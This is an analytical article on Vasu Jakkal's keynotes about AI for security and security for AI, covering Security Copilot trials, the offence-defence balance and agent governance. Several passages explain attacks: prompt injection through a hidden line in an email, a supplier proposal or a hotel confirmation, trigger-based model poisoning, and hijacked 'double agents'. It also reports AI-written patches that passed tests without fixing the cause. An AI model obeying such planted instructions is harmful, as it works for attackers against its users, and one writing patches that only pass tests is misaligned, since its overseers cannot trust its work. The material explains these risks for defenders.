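# Vasu Jakkal's keynotes on AI and security at Microsoft Secure and the RSA Conference

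## The speaker, the two events and the record of the talks

Vasu Jakkal is a technology executive who led the business side of Microsoft's security division from 2020 until mid-2026. Between March 2023 and March 2026 she gave six keynotes on artificial intelligence and security: two at Microsoft Secure, an online Microsoft event, and four at the RSA Conference, the security industry's large annual meeting in San Francisco. Throughout the talks she argued that AI can shift the advantage from attackers to defenders, and that organisations need both "AI for security", meaning AI systems that do defensive work, and "security for AI", meaning protection for the AI systems themselves.

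### The speaker

According to CRN's *Microsoft’s Vasu Jakkal Reveals Security Leadership Role Departure*, Jakkal left the network-equipment maker Brocade in 2017 as vice president of corporate marketing and strategy, then spent about three years as chief marketing officer of FireEye, a security company known for investigating break-ins. In 2020 she joined Microsoft, where she became corporate vice president for security, compliance, identity, management and privacy. Her LinkedIn profile described this as a $20 billion business and listed overall strategy, product positioning, media relations and "industry thought leadership" among her duties. Conference keynotes fall under the last of these. She ran the marketing of the products presented in the talks, which is relevant when judging what she said.

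Charlie Bell, a former Amazon Web Services executive, headed Microsoft's security engineering while Jakkal worked on strategy and marketing. He joined in September 2021 to lead the security division, according to CRN's *Microsoft Hires Ex-Google Cloud President Hayete Gallot As New Security Chief*, and Gallot took over from him in 2026. This division of labour fits Jakkal's speaker biography from the RSA Conference, in which she was responsible for "crafting the strategy" and for bringing products to market, and worked with others on what the products would be. Bell appeared with her at both Microsoft Secure keynotes.

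Jakkal announced her departure on LinkedIn on Tuesday 30 June 2026, the last day of Microsoft's fiscal year, and named no next employer.

### The two events

In a post for Microsoft, Jakkal presented Microsoft Secure as a new annual event and promised six hours of announcements and strategy. The first edition took place on 28 March 2023, and Microsoft put its audience at more than 20,000 security professionals. The March 2024 edition ran for two hours, and Microsoft described it as a "digital showcase" focused on product announcements. The two 2025 editions lasted an hour each. Microsoft Secure is best understood as a launch event, because the company chose the speakers, the customers who appeared and the products on show.

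The RSA Conference, now called RSAC Conference, is an industry-wide event with talks and a trade fair. It takes place at the Moscone Center in San Francisco and lasts most of a week each spring. Microsoft put attendance at more than 40,000 in 2025, and Acohido (2026), in *RSAC 2026*, reported 44,000 a year later. Main-stage keynotes last about twenty minutes, and sponsors fill some of the slots. Jakkal was already a familiar speaker there when AI became her subject. Microsoft had her on the main stage on 7 June 2022 with a talk called "Innovation, Ingenuity, and Inclusivity", five months before ChatGPT was released.

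Microsoft also holds its own event, Pre-Day, on the Sunday before the conference starts. Jakkal regularly spoke at it, and in 2023 her twenty-minute talk there was also called a "keynote". The Pre-Day speeches are separate from the talks on the conference stage, though the two are easy to confuse in Microsoft's publicity.

Microsoft used the two events in sequence. In 2023, Jakkal launched a product at Microsoft Secure and, exactly four weeks later, made the general case for AI in cyber defence at the RSA Conference. In her account of the RSA week, written for Microsoft, she called Pre-Day an "amplification" of the earlier announcements.

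### Security Copilot and some basic terms

The product was Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff. It was built on GPT-4, a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Jakkal described how the assistant worked in the launch post of 28 March 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). An analyst types a question or an instruction in ordinary language. A second model, which Microsoft built for security work, then picks the "skills" and database queries that will get the most out of GPT-4. A skill packages an expert's way of doing a task such as hunting for intruders or responding to an incident. The system also uses Microsoft's intelligence about attackers, which the company said was based on more than 65 trillion signals a day. The analyst gets back, for example, a summary of an incident or step-by-step guidance on what to do next.

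Jakkal acknowledged in the same post that the assistant "doesn't always get everything right". Users could flag bad answers, and Microsoft would adjust the system in response. The company also promised not to use customers' data to train the underlying foundation models.

Security Copilot was not yet on sale at either event in spring 2023. It was in private preview during the RSA Conference that April, and Microsoft set its general release for 1 April 2024 under the name Copilot for Security. The company later returned to the original name.

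The assistant's main users work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to alerts. From 2025 the talks shifted focus from assistants to agents. An AI agent is a system that takes several steps toward a goal, using tools and accounts. The industry calls such systems "agentic AI". Microsoft introduced its first Security Copilot agents in March 2025, including one that sorts through reports of suspicious email.

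Agents bring their own danger, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads so that the system acts for the attacker. For example, an email could contain a line telling an agent that sorts mail to mark it as harmless. One defence that Microsoft recommends is zero trust, a design rule older than generative AI, under which a system verifies every request and grants it the least access it needs.

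### The talks

| Date | Event and title | Co-speaker | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2023 | Microsoft Secure, opening keynote | Charlie Bell | AI lets defenders respond in minutes and take back an advantage that attackers have held |
| 25 April 2023 | RSA Conference, "Defending at Machine Speed: Technology's New Frontier" | None | AI adds speed to human expertise and can help close the gap between attack and defence |
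| 13 March 2024 | Microsoft Secure, "The future of security is here" | Charlie Bell | Defenders should use generative AI, and organisations need tools to secure and govern it |
| 7 May 2024 | RSA Conference, "Securing AI: What We've Learned and What Comes Next" | None | AI changes the threats, so organisations must design, deploy and govern it securely |
| 28 April 2025 | RSAC, "Security in the Age of Agentic AI" | None | Agents will transform security work, and securing them has to come first |
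| 23 March 2026 | RSAC, "Ambient and Autonomous Security: Building Trust in the Agentic AI Era" | Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the United Arab Emirates' cybersecurity chief | Defence must be part of every layer and run largely by itself, with agents in plain view |

Microsoft scheduled Jakkal's RSA Conference talks for a Tuesday afternoon in both 2023 and 2024, and listed her 2026 talk for a Monday afternoon. For the first Microsoft Secure, the company planned to have its president, Brad Smith, join her at the end of the keynote block to discuss geopolitics and corporate responsibility.

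The 2025 talk took place on Monday 28 April. Microsoft announced it for 4:40 that afternoon and called that day 1, and *The Ultimate Guide to Microsoft Security at RSAC 2025*, by the company blogger oarmstrong (2025), gives the same time and places it on the West Stage. The keynote also features in ITPro's *RSAC Conference Day One*, and Friedman (2025) published a story about it on the Tuesday, *Microsoft executive calls for security considerations to address agentic artificial intelligence*. Conference Intel's machine-written summary, *Security in the Age of Agentic AI*, instead puts the talk on "Day 2", possibly because it counts the official opening date, Sunday 27 April, as the first day.

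Jakkal was also listed as a presenter at Microsoft Secure in 2025, for the one-hour edition on 30 September. Microsoft's *Unify your security for the AI era* named her first among six presenters. For the 9 April edition, *AI innovation requires AI security* (oarmstrong, 2025) promised "Microsoft Security leaders" but named nobody, so it does not show whether she spoke there.

The message of the September edition is clear from a first-person post that Microsoft published with it. Sentinel, the company's system for collecting and searching security data, was to become a platform on which AI agents do the routine work while analysts review and approve the results. The post also covered new controls for the agents. Around the same time, Jakkal told the press that AI "is becoming the operating system of modern defense", which Cloud Wars quoted in its coverage of the Sentinel launch. No evidence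 links the quote to the broadcast itself.

### What survives, and in whose words

The conference talks of 2023 and 2024 are the best documented, because the RSA Conference put both on YouTube. The course directory Class Central lists them at 21 and 22 minutes in its entries *Defending at Machine Speed* and *Securing AI*. For 2023 there is also Jakkal's own recap, in which she wrote that AI "is causing a paradigm shift", and a short account by the security company Expel, *RSA Conference day 2 recap*. For 2024 there is a transcript of an interview she gave to two industry analysts during the conference, Futurum Group's *Security Above All Else*. It is one of the few sources here that record her speaking unscripted.

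Microsoft also recorded the March 2023 keynote and offered it on demand. Its written recap quotes the two speakers separately. Jakkal called Security Copilot "the first and only generative AI security product" to build on the full power of GPT-4, and Bell described the product as a "better together" story.

The March 2024 keynote is the least well documented of the talks. The event's on-demand page, Microsoft's *Security for all in the age of AI*, offered a recording to people who signed in, but no public transcript has been found. The title is also uncertain. The one in the table comes from a programme in *Microsoft Secure 2024* (oarmstrong, 2024), published three weeks before the event, and no session on the on-demand page has that name. The page lists four sessions, three of which match the product demonstrations in the programme, so the fourth, "Empowering security teams in the age of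 AI", is almost certainly the keynote under a new title. The previews are good evidence that Microsoft meant to announce new features for Copilot for Security, under the heading "AI for security", and tools for "securing and governing AI". They don't show how Jakkal argued for either, and any quotation attributed to the talk solely on their basis comes from Microsoft's publicity.

The written record of the 2025 talk consists mainly of an abstract and press reports. The abstract appears on the conference's page, RSA Conference's *Security in the Age of Agentic AI*, and almost word for word in Microsoft's schedule, so the two count as one source. The text probably came from Microsoft. Friedman's report is more useful because it records Jakkal saying in the hall that "AI must start with security" and then discussing the identity and permissions of agents: what they can do, what they can access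 and whom they should work with.

Acohido reported one of the figures from the 2026 talk, a projection of 1.3 billion AI agents in operation by 2028, which Jakkal took from the market-research firm IDC. Microsoft's recap, *Security innovation for the agentic era*, paraphrases her remarks on "frontier organizations", in which people and agents work together.

Jakkal may not have written every sentence in the company posts she signed. Her launch post of March 2023 carries her name, as the index of Microsoft's blog confirms, and ends with the thought that successful security "is, and will continue to be, a human endeavor". The same sentence and most of the paragraph around it appear a few weeks later in Microsoft's preview of the RSA Conference, which refers to Jakkal in the third person. Either the preview's writer copied from her or both used shared company copy. It is fair to hold Jakkal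 to the claims in posts she signed, but only the recordings and the direct quotations show how she put them to an audience.

The best-known phrase of the 2026 talk had appeared in an earlier Microsoft post. *Ambient and autonomous security for the agentic era* (2025), published on 18 November for Microsoft's Ignite conference, declared that security must be "ambient and autonomous, like the AI it protects" and announced new features across five product lines. Jakkal repeated the phrase at RSAC four months later.

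## The claim that AI can tip the balance toward defenders

Jakkal made the case that AI would give defenders the upper hand twice in the spring of 2023, first in the post that launched Security Copilot and then on stage at the RSA Conference. She did not lay it out step by step, but it rests on three premises:

1. Defenders fight an asymmetric battle and lack the people for it. In her launch post for Microsoft, Jakkal put the shortage at 3.4 million unfilled security jobs.
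2. A team's scarcest resource is skilled attention, and AI supplies more of it. With Security Copilot, she wrote, defenders can respond "within minutes instead of hours or days".
3. Defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, because a model that is good at security also needs data on a huge scale and intelligence about attackers. Microsoft has both, thanks to its 65 trillion daily signals.

If all three hold, AI tips the balance toward defenders. Jakkal described the asymmetry most clearly at Microsoft's Ignite conference that November, where she said security teams "must protect everything, while attackers only need to find one weak point", according to SiliconANGLE's *Broad collection of security products announced at Microsoft Ignite* (2023). In its post for the event, Microsoft (2023) wrote that defenders also have an advantage because they know how their own systems are set up before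 an attack begins.

The argument depends mainly on the premise about data. A shortage of staff and a tool that saves time are good reasons for defenders to want AI, but if attackers save just as much time, the balance doesn't change. Jakkal blurred this difference at the RSA Conference when she said, "We don't have people to solve our challenges. We need AI" (quoted in CRN's *5 Big Statements From Cybersecurity Leaders At RSAC 2023*, 2023). Defenders could need AI even if it helped attackers more. Microsoft also had huge amounts of security data before GPT-4, when, by Jakkal's own account, the odds were against defenders. So the argument holds only if language models make that data far more useful than it was, and the number of signals is no evidence that they do.

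At RSA, Jakkal also spoke hopefully about what AI could do for people in the security profession. Expel reported that she expected it to take over much of the repetitive work of junior analysts, help newcomers into the profession and guide their learning. It could also break down barriers to diversity by giving everyone the same access to information. She warned that these benefits would not come automatically, because a model trained only on certain sources would reproduce their bias in its answers. She wanted a wide range of people to use and prompt the models, but this is a weak remedy for Security Copilot, because its foundation models were not to be trained on customers' data. Her hopes for newcomers are also in tension with automating repetitive work, because newcomers have usually learned the job by doing that work.

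### How the attackers changed from talk to talk

The 2023 launch post describes AI only as a tool for defenders. By May 2024, Jakkal was describing it as a tool for both sides. Attackers could use it to produce malware and new variants quickly, crack passwords "more intelligently", write phishing messages that exploit curiosity, and imitate someone's voice from three seconds of speech, according to ITPro's *Microsoft security boss warns AI insecurity 'unprecedented' as tech goes mainstream* (2024).

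In 2025 she gave a similar list, adding the search for new software flaws, but described these as things attackers were already doing. She said they were using AI "to get more productive", according to Digitpatrox's *Governance is an irreplaceable role* (2025), a copy of an ITPro report. She also made a new argument for diversity, saying that because attackers come from all backgrounds, defenders and the AI they build need the same range of perspectives to anticipate them.

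Jakkal went further in her 2026 talk, saying that AI-enabled attacks were "structurally different" as well as faster (ITPro, *Observability will be key to agentic AI safety, says Microsoft Security exec*, 2026). She said organisations had relied on separate tools, fixed policies and human response, while attackers "think in graphs" and could now use agents to move across those graphs continuously.

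A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points joined by lines. Here the points are accounts, machines and stores of data, and a line means that one gives access to another. Suppose that a contractor's laptop holds a saved password for a help-desk account, that the help desk can reset an administrator's password, and that the administrator can read the customer records. An attacker who tricks the contractor into opening a malicious file can then follow this path:

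laptop → help-desk account → administrator's account → customer records

Three teams could each check their own part of the path and find nothing wrong, because the laptop is up to date, the help desk needs to reset passwords, and the administrator needs the database. The danger comes from the combination of the three. An AI agent could continuously search thousands of accounts for such combinations at little cost.

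However, defenders can use the same map. If the company stops the help desk from resetting administrators' passwords, it breaks this path and every other path that relies on that step. Microsoft was already selling "attack path analysis" in 2023, so neither the idea nor the tools were new in 2026. AI changes the speed and cost of the search. Jakkal's own examples were less dramatic than her phrase. Microsoft had mostly seen attackers use AI to improve familiar methods, such as writing better phishing lures and debugging malware. Her strongest cases were Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet, two North Korean groups that used AI to help fabricate identities and then misuse legitimate access for long periods.

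### The password figures

Jakkal often illustrated the growing threat with the number of password attacks Microsoft detects. In November 2023 the company reported a rise from 579 a second to more than 4,000 within two years. At RSAC in 2025 Jakkal said the rate had risen from 4,000 a second when she spoke the year before to 7,000, or "600 million attacks a day".

The arithmetic is right. A day has 86,400 seconds, so 7,000 attacks a second come to about 605 million a day, up 75% from about 346 million at 4,000 a second. The rise may have taken longer than a year, because the 4,000 figure was already six months old when Jakkal gave her 2024 talk.

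But these figures count attempts, which take little effort. A simple script can try one common password on a million accounts and fail every time, and the count would still rise by a million. The count can also rise because Microsoft has more customers or detects more of the attempts. The figures don't show that attackers used AI, either. Guessing passwords in bulk has never required it, and roughly half of the two-year period in which the rate grew sevenfold came before the release of ChatGPT. A better measure would be the number of accounts attackers took over and the share of those cases in which AI made a difference.

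### How much time Security Copilot saves

Microsoft's researchers have tested the claim that AI relieves overstretched analysts. Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper*, recruited 149 novices and 147 security professionals from outside the company. They all worked on two staged attacks in Microsoft's Defender software, one involving ransomware and the other email fraud. They had to analyse scripts, answer questions about the incident, choose a response and write a summary. Half of them, chosen at random, had Security Copilot.

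The professionals with Copilot were about 23% faster than the control group would have been at the same level of accuracy, and their answers were 7% more accurate. Novices were 26% faster and 35% more accurate. Microsoft had advertised a 44% gain in accuracy for novices in November 2023, before the researchers changed how they cleaned the data and revised the novice results.

The gains were uneven. Professionals with Copilot were 26% slower at choosing a response, the task closest to Jakkal's promise of responding within minutes. Edelman and colleagues blamed the tool, which often took more than 20 seconds to open, a long delay for a short task. The professionals' summaries contained 49% more of the key facts with Copilot, but the professionals could paste in text that Copilot wrote, and the language model that graded the summaries did not check for unsupported claims. Novices thought Copilot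 had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group finished only five minutes later, partly because many of its members gave up. The researchers acknowledged that they had chosen tasks that closely matched what the product could do.

In a second randomised trial, IT administrators dealt with sign-in problems, device policies and faulty devices. Bono and Xu (2024) found in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* that those with Copilot were about 35% more accurate and took about 30% less time.

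Results from daily work are harder to interpret. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, using records of 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024. In the third month after adoption, the adopters' time to resolve an incident had fallen 30% relative to the other group's. This result was barely statistically significant, and there was no significant effect in the first two months. The researchers cautioned that they could not prove Copilot was the cause, since an organisation might hire more analysts at the same time as it buys Copilot, and the organisations that expect the largest benefit are the most likely to buy it.

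These gains are useful but much smaller than the step from hours or days to minutes. A 23% saving cuts an hour's work to 46 minutes. In the live study, adopters took an average of 58 minutes per incident before they had Copilot, so a 30% cut saves about 17 minutes. The study also excluded incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve, so it provides no evidence about those that last for days.

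The agents that Microsoft introduced in 2025 did better, because they take over whole parts of a job. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 analysts sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. With the agent, they found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work. About 83% of this gain came from the agent sorting the queue, which lets a company close, without human review, the emails the agent judges harmless. The factor of 6.5 also depends on the agent making no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails in the sample. When Bono assumed an accuracy of 80% and a larger share of malicious emails, the factor fell to 3.1.

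Bono planted errors in the agent's verdicts to see how people dealt with them. When the agent wrongly labelled a malicious email as harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. Bono took this as a reason to let the agent close emails it labels harmless on its own, since human review would add little. The finding is awkward for an argument about asymmetry, because an attacker may need only one email to get through. At 80% accuracy, the agent did not significantly improve the share of malicious emails caught.

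Another agent suggests changes to the rules that govern who may sign in and under what conditions. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) tested the agent with 162 administrators and reported that it raised their accuracy by 48% and cut the time they took by 43%.

Microsoft employees ran all of these studies on Microsoft's products. They published some results unfavourable to the company, which makes the rest more credible. But the studies measured time and accuracy on particular tasks, and faster analysts do not necessarily mean fewer successful attacks. The best reason to expect some effect is the backlog of unresolved incidents. Bono, Grana and Xu cite an estimate from the security company Vectra AI that as many as 67% of incidents go unresolved. Analysts could use the time saved on one incident to investigate another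 that nobody would otherwise have looked at.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Researchers discuss this question under the name "offence-defence balance", a term from military studies for how much each side must invest to win. Attackers are short of skilled labour too, though the first premise treats the shortage as the defenders' problem. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If labour is what limits attackers, AI eases their shortage as well. They can also use AI to clone a voice or write a convincing email without 65 trillion signals a day.

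The October 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) pairs the asymmetry with a point that favours defenders. An attacker needs just one critical flaw to get started, but most attacks then require several more actions, and each gives the defender a chance to detect the attack.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a company has 100 possible openings and closes each with 99% reliability. The chance that it closes all of them is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so an attacker who tries them all has a 63% chance of getting in. Suppose the attacker must then take five more steps, and the company has a one-in-five chance of catching each. The chance of getting through all five is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, so the attacker's overall chance of success falls to about 21%. If AI doubled the company's chance of catching each step, the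 overall figure would fall to about 5%. If AI instead let the attacker finish before anyone could react, it would rise back toward 63%. The example treats the steps as independent, which real ones are not, but it shows why Jakkal emphasized speed so much.

There is some experimental evidence against the view that AI must favour attackers. In the contests studied in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. When a defence counted only if the system also stayed available, there was no statistically significant difference between the agents' success at defending and at breaking in. This evidence is limited because both sides worked under the same constraints. Outside a contest, a hospital may take months to fix a flaw that an attacker can exploit in a day.

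Research generally suggests that AI could tip the balance toward either attackers or defenders. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), work on defensive AI may also speed up attacks, since a tool that finds flaws for a defender can do the same for an attacker. The first premise of Jakkal's argument therefore holds in part, but neither this research nor her talks establish the third.

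### More flaws found than fixed

Events in 2026 tested this argument. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year by 13 November, while a different count found 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers said that most of the new flaws were found using AI.

Since April 2026, the AI company Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic's public records listed 37,966 findings by early November. Only 217 were marked as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the total had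 grown by almost 12,000 in two months, while the number of fixes had grown by 15.

These figures make the project look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared them with Anthropic's dashboard, which shows published fixes for 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers, or about one in eight. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can also use Mythos to repair their own products, and those repairs do not appear in the public records. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it also has a commercial interest in the subject.

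Even by the more favorable count, fixing lags far behind finding because skilled people are scarce. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which it had reviewed about 6,000, and described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Some of the work then falls on volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic because they did not describe vulnerabilities. According to Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026), Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws that Mythos had found. In these cases AI has increased the demand for skilled work, which it was supposed to reduce.

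AI can write fixes too, but not yet reliably enough to close the gap. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two mid-2026 models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six serious, complex flaws. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without changing how the software behaved. They often fixed only part of the problem, or added code that passed the tests but left the cause in place.

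Jakkal's side has a good reply, and much of it comes from one of Glasswing's harshest critics. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a study for VulnCheck, found that attackers exploit very few of the flaws that become public. In the first half of 2026, newly exploited flaws amounted to 1.4% of newly published ones, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers exploited flaws found with AI no more often than others, using 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, much as in the two previous years. Garrity concluded that, for now, giving defenders access to the most advanced models is more likely to help them than to help attackers. Jakkal could add that her case in 2023 was mainly about detecting and responding to attacks, and that a faster security team can still stop an intruder who has entered through an unfixed flaw.

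The low share is less reassuring than it looks, because the number of newly exploited flaws still grew by 10% in six months. The share fell because the number of published flaws grew faster, by 45%. The typical time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of its exploitation also dropped, from 120 days in 2025 to 80. If attackers ignore nearly all flaws, finding thousands more helps defenders less than one would expect from the totals.

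Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). They attributed the rise mainly to attacks on flaws that already had a fix, and thought attackers might be using AI to compare a program's old and new versions and work out what the fix had changed. An organisation that is slow to install updates can therefore be in more danger after a fix comes out than before.

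## "AI for security" and "security for AI"

From late 2023, Jakkal paired her argument for using AI in defence with an argument for defending AI, because attackers can target the AI systems that help defenders. "AI for security" means using AI for defensive work such as detecting, investigating and responding to attacks. "Security for AI" means protecting AI systems, and the data and accounts they use, from attack, leakage and misuse. A bank practises AI for security when it investigates a suspicious sign-in with Security Copilot, and security for AI when it stops its customer chatbot from revealing other people's balances.

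### Where the pairing came from

Jakkal's talks in spring 2023 dealt almost entirely with AI for security. Microsoft published her launch post under the subtitle "Empowering defenders at the speed of AI". The post came closest to discussing security for AI in its promise about customers' data.

The two phrases appeared together that November in the title of Microsoft's post for the Ignite conference, which announced an "expansion of AI for security and security for AI". Jakkal almost certainly wrote the post, because its author mentions presenting a keynote with Charlie Bell, and BizTech's *Microsoft Ignite 2023* (2023) places Jakkal in that session with Bell.

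Jakkal did not coin the phrase, which was the title of an academic conference panel two years earlier and may well be older. In *AI for Security and Security for AI*, Bertino, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2021) contrasted the industry's use of AI to detect intrusions and malware with attacks that subvert AI systems.

oarmstrong listed both subjects in the programme for Microsoft Secure in March 2024, as "AI for security, securing AI". Jakkal's RSA Conference talk that May was mainly about security for AI. But in the post announcing it, Microsoft's *New capabilities to help you secure your AI transformation* (2024), she predicted that organisations that both used AI for security and secured their AI would be the lasting leaders in their markets.

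The clearest record of Jakkal saying both phrases is the transcript of an August 2025 investor event, *Microsoft at Deutsche Bank's 2025 Technology Conference* (2025). She speaks of "using AI for security" and "security for AI, you have to secure all of this AI". The distinction was already common in the industry. Cisco's product chief, Jeetu Patel, had made it that April in the same RSAC session as Jakkal, according to ITPro's *RSAC Conference 2025 live* (2025).

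Microsoft kept the distinction between "AI for security" and "security for AI" after Jakkal left, but worded it more loosely. Borkar (2026) wrote of "protecting and defending" in *The CISO's evolving role*. The summary of *Security for the agentic era, powered by Microsoft Perception* (Holeček, 2026) pairs defending against threats with securing agents.

### Discover, protect and govern

At the RSA Conference in 2024, Jakkal recommended three steps for securing AI, which ITPro reported as discover, protect and govern. To see what these involve, suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions by searching any company files the person asking can open. Years ago, someone saved a spreadsheet of salaries in a folder open to everyone, and nobody noticed because nobody had a reason to look there. Now an employee asks what managers earn, and the assistant finds the spreadsheet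 in seconds, without a break-in or any violation of file permissions.

1. Discover. The company lists the AI tools its staff use, including those they adopted without asking, and works out what each tool can reach. It finds the assistant, the exposed spreadsheet and a public chatbot into which two salespeople paste contracts.
2. Protect. The company closes the folder, labels the spreadsheet confidential and stops the assistant from using files with that label. It also blocks staff from pasting contracts into the public chatbot.
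3. Govern. The company decides who may use the assistant and for what, keeps records, trains its staff and checks the arrangement against the law.

Microsoft sold products for each step. By November 2023 one of them covered more than 400 generative AI apps. In May 2024 the company added templates for checking compliance with the European Union's AI Act and three other sets of rules. It also added a feature that finds unlabelled files Copilot draws on, because a rule that blocks confidential files doesn't protect those without labels.

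Jakkal described the purpose of governance as broader than compliance. "Governance is about human agency", she said, meaning that people should decide how to build, deploy and use the technology safely.

She also warned of model poisoning, prompt injection and risks to training data. In model poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model so that it misbehaves, sometimes only when a particular trigger appears. The staff assistant might work normally until someone asks about a certain supplier, and then leave out every complaint about it. With prompt injection, the supplier could influence the assistant without changing the model, by sending a proposal with a hidden line that tells it to recommend the supplier's bid. Attackers can also tamper with training data, and a model trained on confidential records may reveal them in its answers.

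Discover, protect and govern works best against leaks such as the salary spreadsheet. Tight permissions limit the damage from prompt injection, but they don't stop the assistant from reading the hidden line. A company that buys its assistant can do even less about poisoning, because the supplier trained the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, recommends that developers treat security and verifiability as basic design goals alongside performance. The supplier has to do that work, and the customer has to take much of it on trust.

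### What agents changed

By 2025 Jakkal was talking mainly about agents. If the staff assistant misinterprets a request, someone gets a bad answer, but an agent that can also send email and edit files may do damage before anyone checks what it did.

Digitpatrox reported that Jakkal wanted organisations to give agents their own identities, verify them explicitly and grant them only the access they need. An agent that uses an employee's account can open everything the employee can, and the logs may not show which of the two deleted a file. If a travel-booking agent has its own account, the company can limit it to calendars, email and the booking system, and can shut it off without locking anyone out.

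She also said that policy had to become dynamic. A static policy suits a job that rarely changes, but an agent might summarise a contract at nine o'clock and pay an invoice at ten. Under a static policy, it would have access to the payment system all day or not at all. A dynamic policy could grant access for that one invoice and then withdraw it. This makes audits harder, because an investigator must reconstruct what the agent had permission to do at a particular minute.

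Jakkal also warned that employees can manipulate agents, citing a figure that insiders cause 20% of data breaches. When she repeated the figure at the investor event, she explained that it included unintentional breaches. It is therefore of little use for estimating how many employees would deliberately trick an agent.

Jakkal called governance an "irreplaceable role" for people, because defenders must make sure that agents do what people intend. Microsoft was already offering an agent that suggests changes to access rules, so agents can do some governance work. Her claim is more convincing if it means that people must make the final decisions and answer for them.

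In the same talk, in April 2025, she forecast that AI would move from level-zero to level-three autonomy within two years. At level zero, a system automates repetitive tasks. Digitpatrox wrote that a level-three system can set its own goals to achieve a more complicated outcome, whereas Jakkal said AI would "create its own sub-goals, maybe change the models itself" and act autonomously. An agent told to investigate a break-in sets a sub-goal when it decides to check the email logs first, but it would be setting its own goal if it decided to investigate something else.

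The forecast runs until April 2027, and its prediction about sub-goals has largely come true. Microsoft (2026) describes an agent that follows evidence across devices, accounts and email, reconstructs an attack and recommends a response. An agent that changed its own model would be a much bigger step. Defenders would have good reason to forbid such changes, since tests of the original model might not apply to the new one.

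### Double agents and the self-defending loop

In her 2026 keynote, Jakkal warned of "double agents", meaning AI agents that attackers have manipulated into working for them. ITPro reported that Microsoft had already observed some. The term also appears in the November 2025 post on ambient and autonomous security, which SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft leans hard on autonomous security for AI agents* (2025) attributes to her.

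Suppose the travel agent reads a hotel confirmation with a hidden instruction to forward the director's itinerary to an outside address. The agent has permission to read the itinerary and send email. Nobody has stolen a password, and each entry in the log looks ordinary.

Jakkal's answer was observability, the ability to see which agents exist, what they can reach and what they do. "We cannot protect what we cannot see", she said, and called for an "observability control plane". In networking, the control plane decides where traffic may go, and other equipment carries it. Microsoft's version for agents is Agent 365. In the November 2025 post, Microsoft described a register of a company's agents, a map of their connections to people and data, and controls that can quarantine unapproved agents or block compromised ones.

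A register like this would help a company find a forgotten agent with far too much access. It would be less useful against the hijacked travel agent, because both the email and the account sending it would be permitted. A person or another AI system would have to recognize that the email had nothing to do with booking travel.

ITPro also reported Microsoft's finding that 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents in daily operations. According to a footnote in Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI end to end* (2026), the figure covers only agents made with two Microsoft tools and in use at some point during 28 days in November 2025. It therefore excludes companies that used only other suppliers' agents, but could apparently include a company where one team tried a single agent.

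Jakkal used the keynote's title phrase, "ambient and autonomous security", to describe how she wanted defence to work. Microsoft explained in its recap that ambient security is part of the environment, across identity, devices, cloud and data, and that autonomous security uses AI to help defenders analyse, prioritise and respond with less effort. On stage Jakkal went further, saying she wanted agents to keep finding, testing and fixing attack paths in an "always on self defending loop".

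In the earlier example, an attacker could get from a contractor's laptop, through the help desk and an administrator's account, to the customer records. One agent would find this path, another would test whether it worked, and a third would remove the help desk's power to reset administrators' passwords. The search would then begin again. The fix would close a real path for attackers, but it could also prolong an outage. If the company's systems failed on a Sunday and the only administrator on duty had forgotten the password, the help desk couldn't reset it. Any company that adopts the loop must therefore decide which fixes agents may make without asking.

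In her 2026 talk, Jakkal listed "human-reliant response" among the weaknesses of older security, yet ITPro's account of the talk also stresses keeping humans in the loop. INFORMS (2026) describes the risk that organisations adopting agents to remove the human bottleneck will also remove the people who used to catch mistakes.

In Microsoft's later product, Perception, "red" agents look for ways to break in, "blue" agents investigate attacks and "green" agents coordinate repairs, while security teams set priorities and approve critical actions. This is safer than full autonomy, but the process can move only as fast as people approve its most important steps.

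### Cases that test the division

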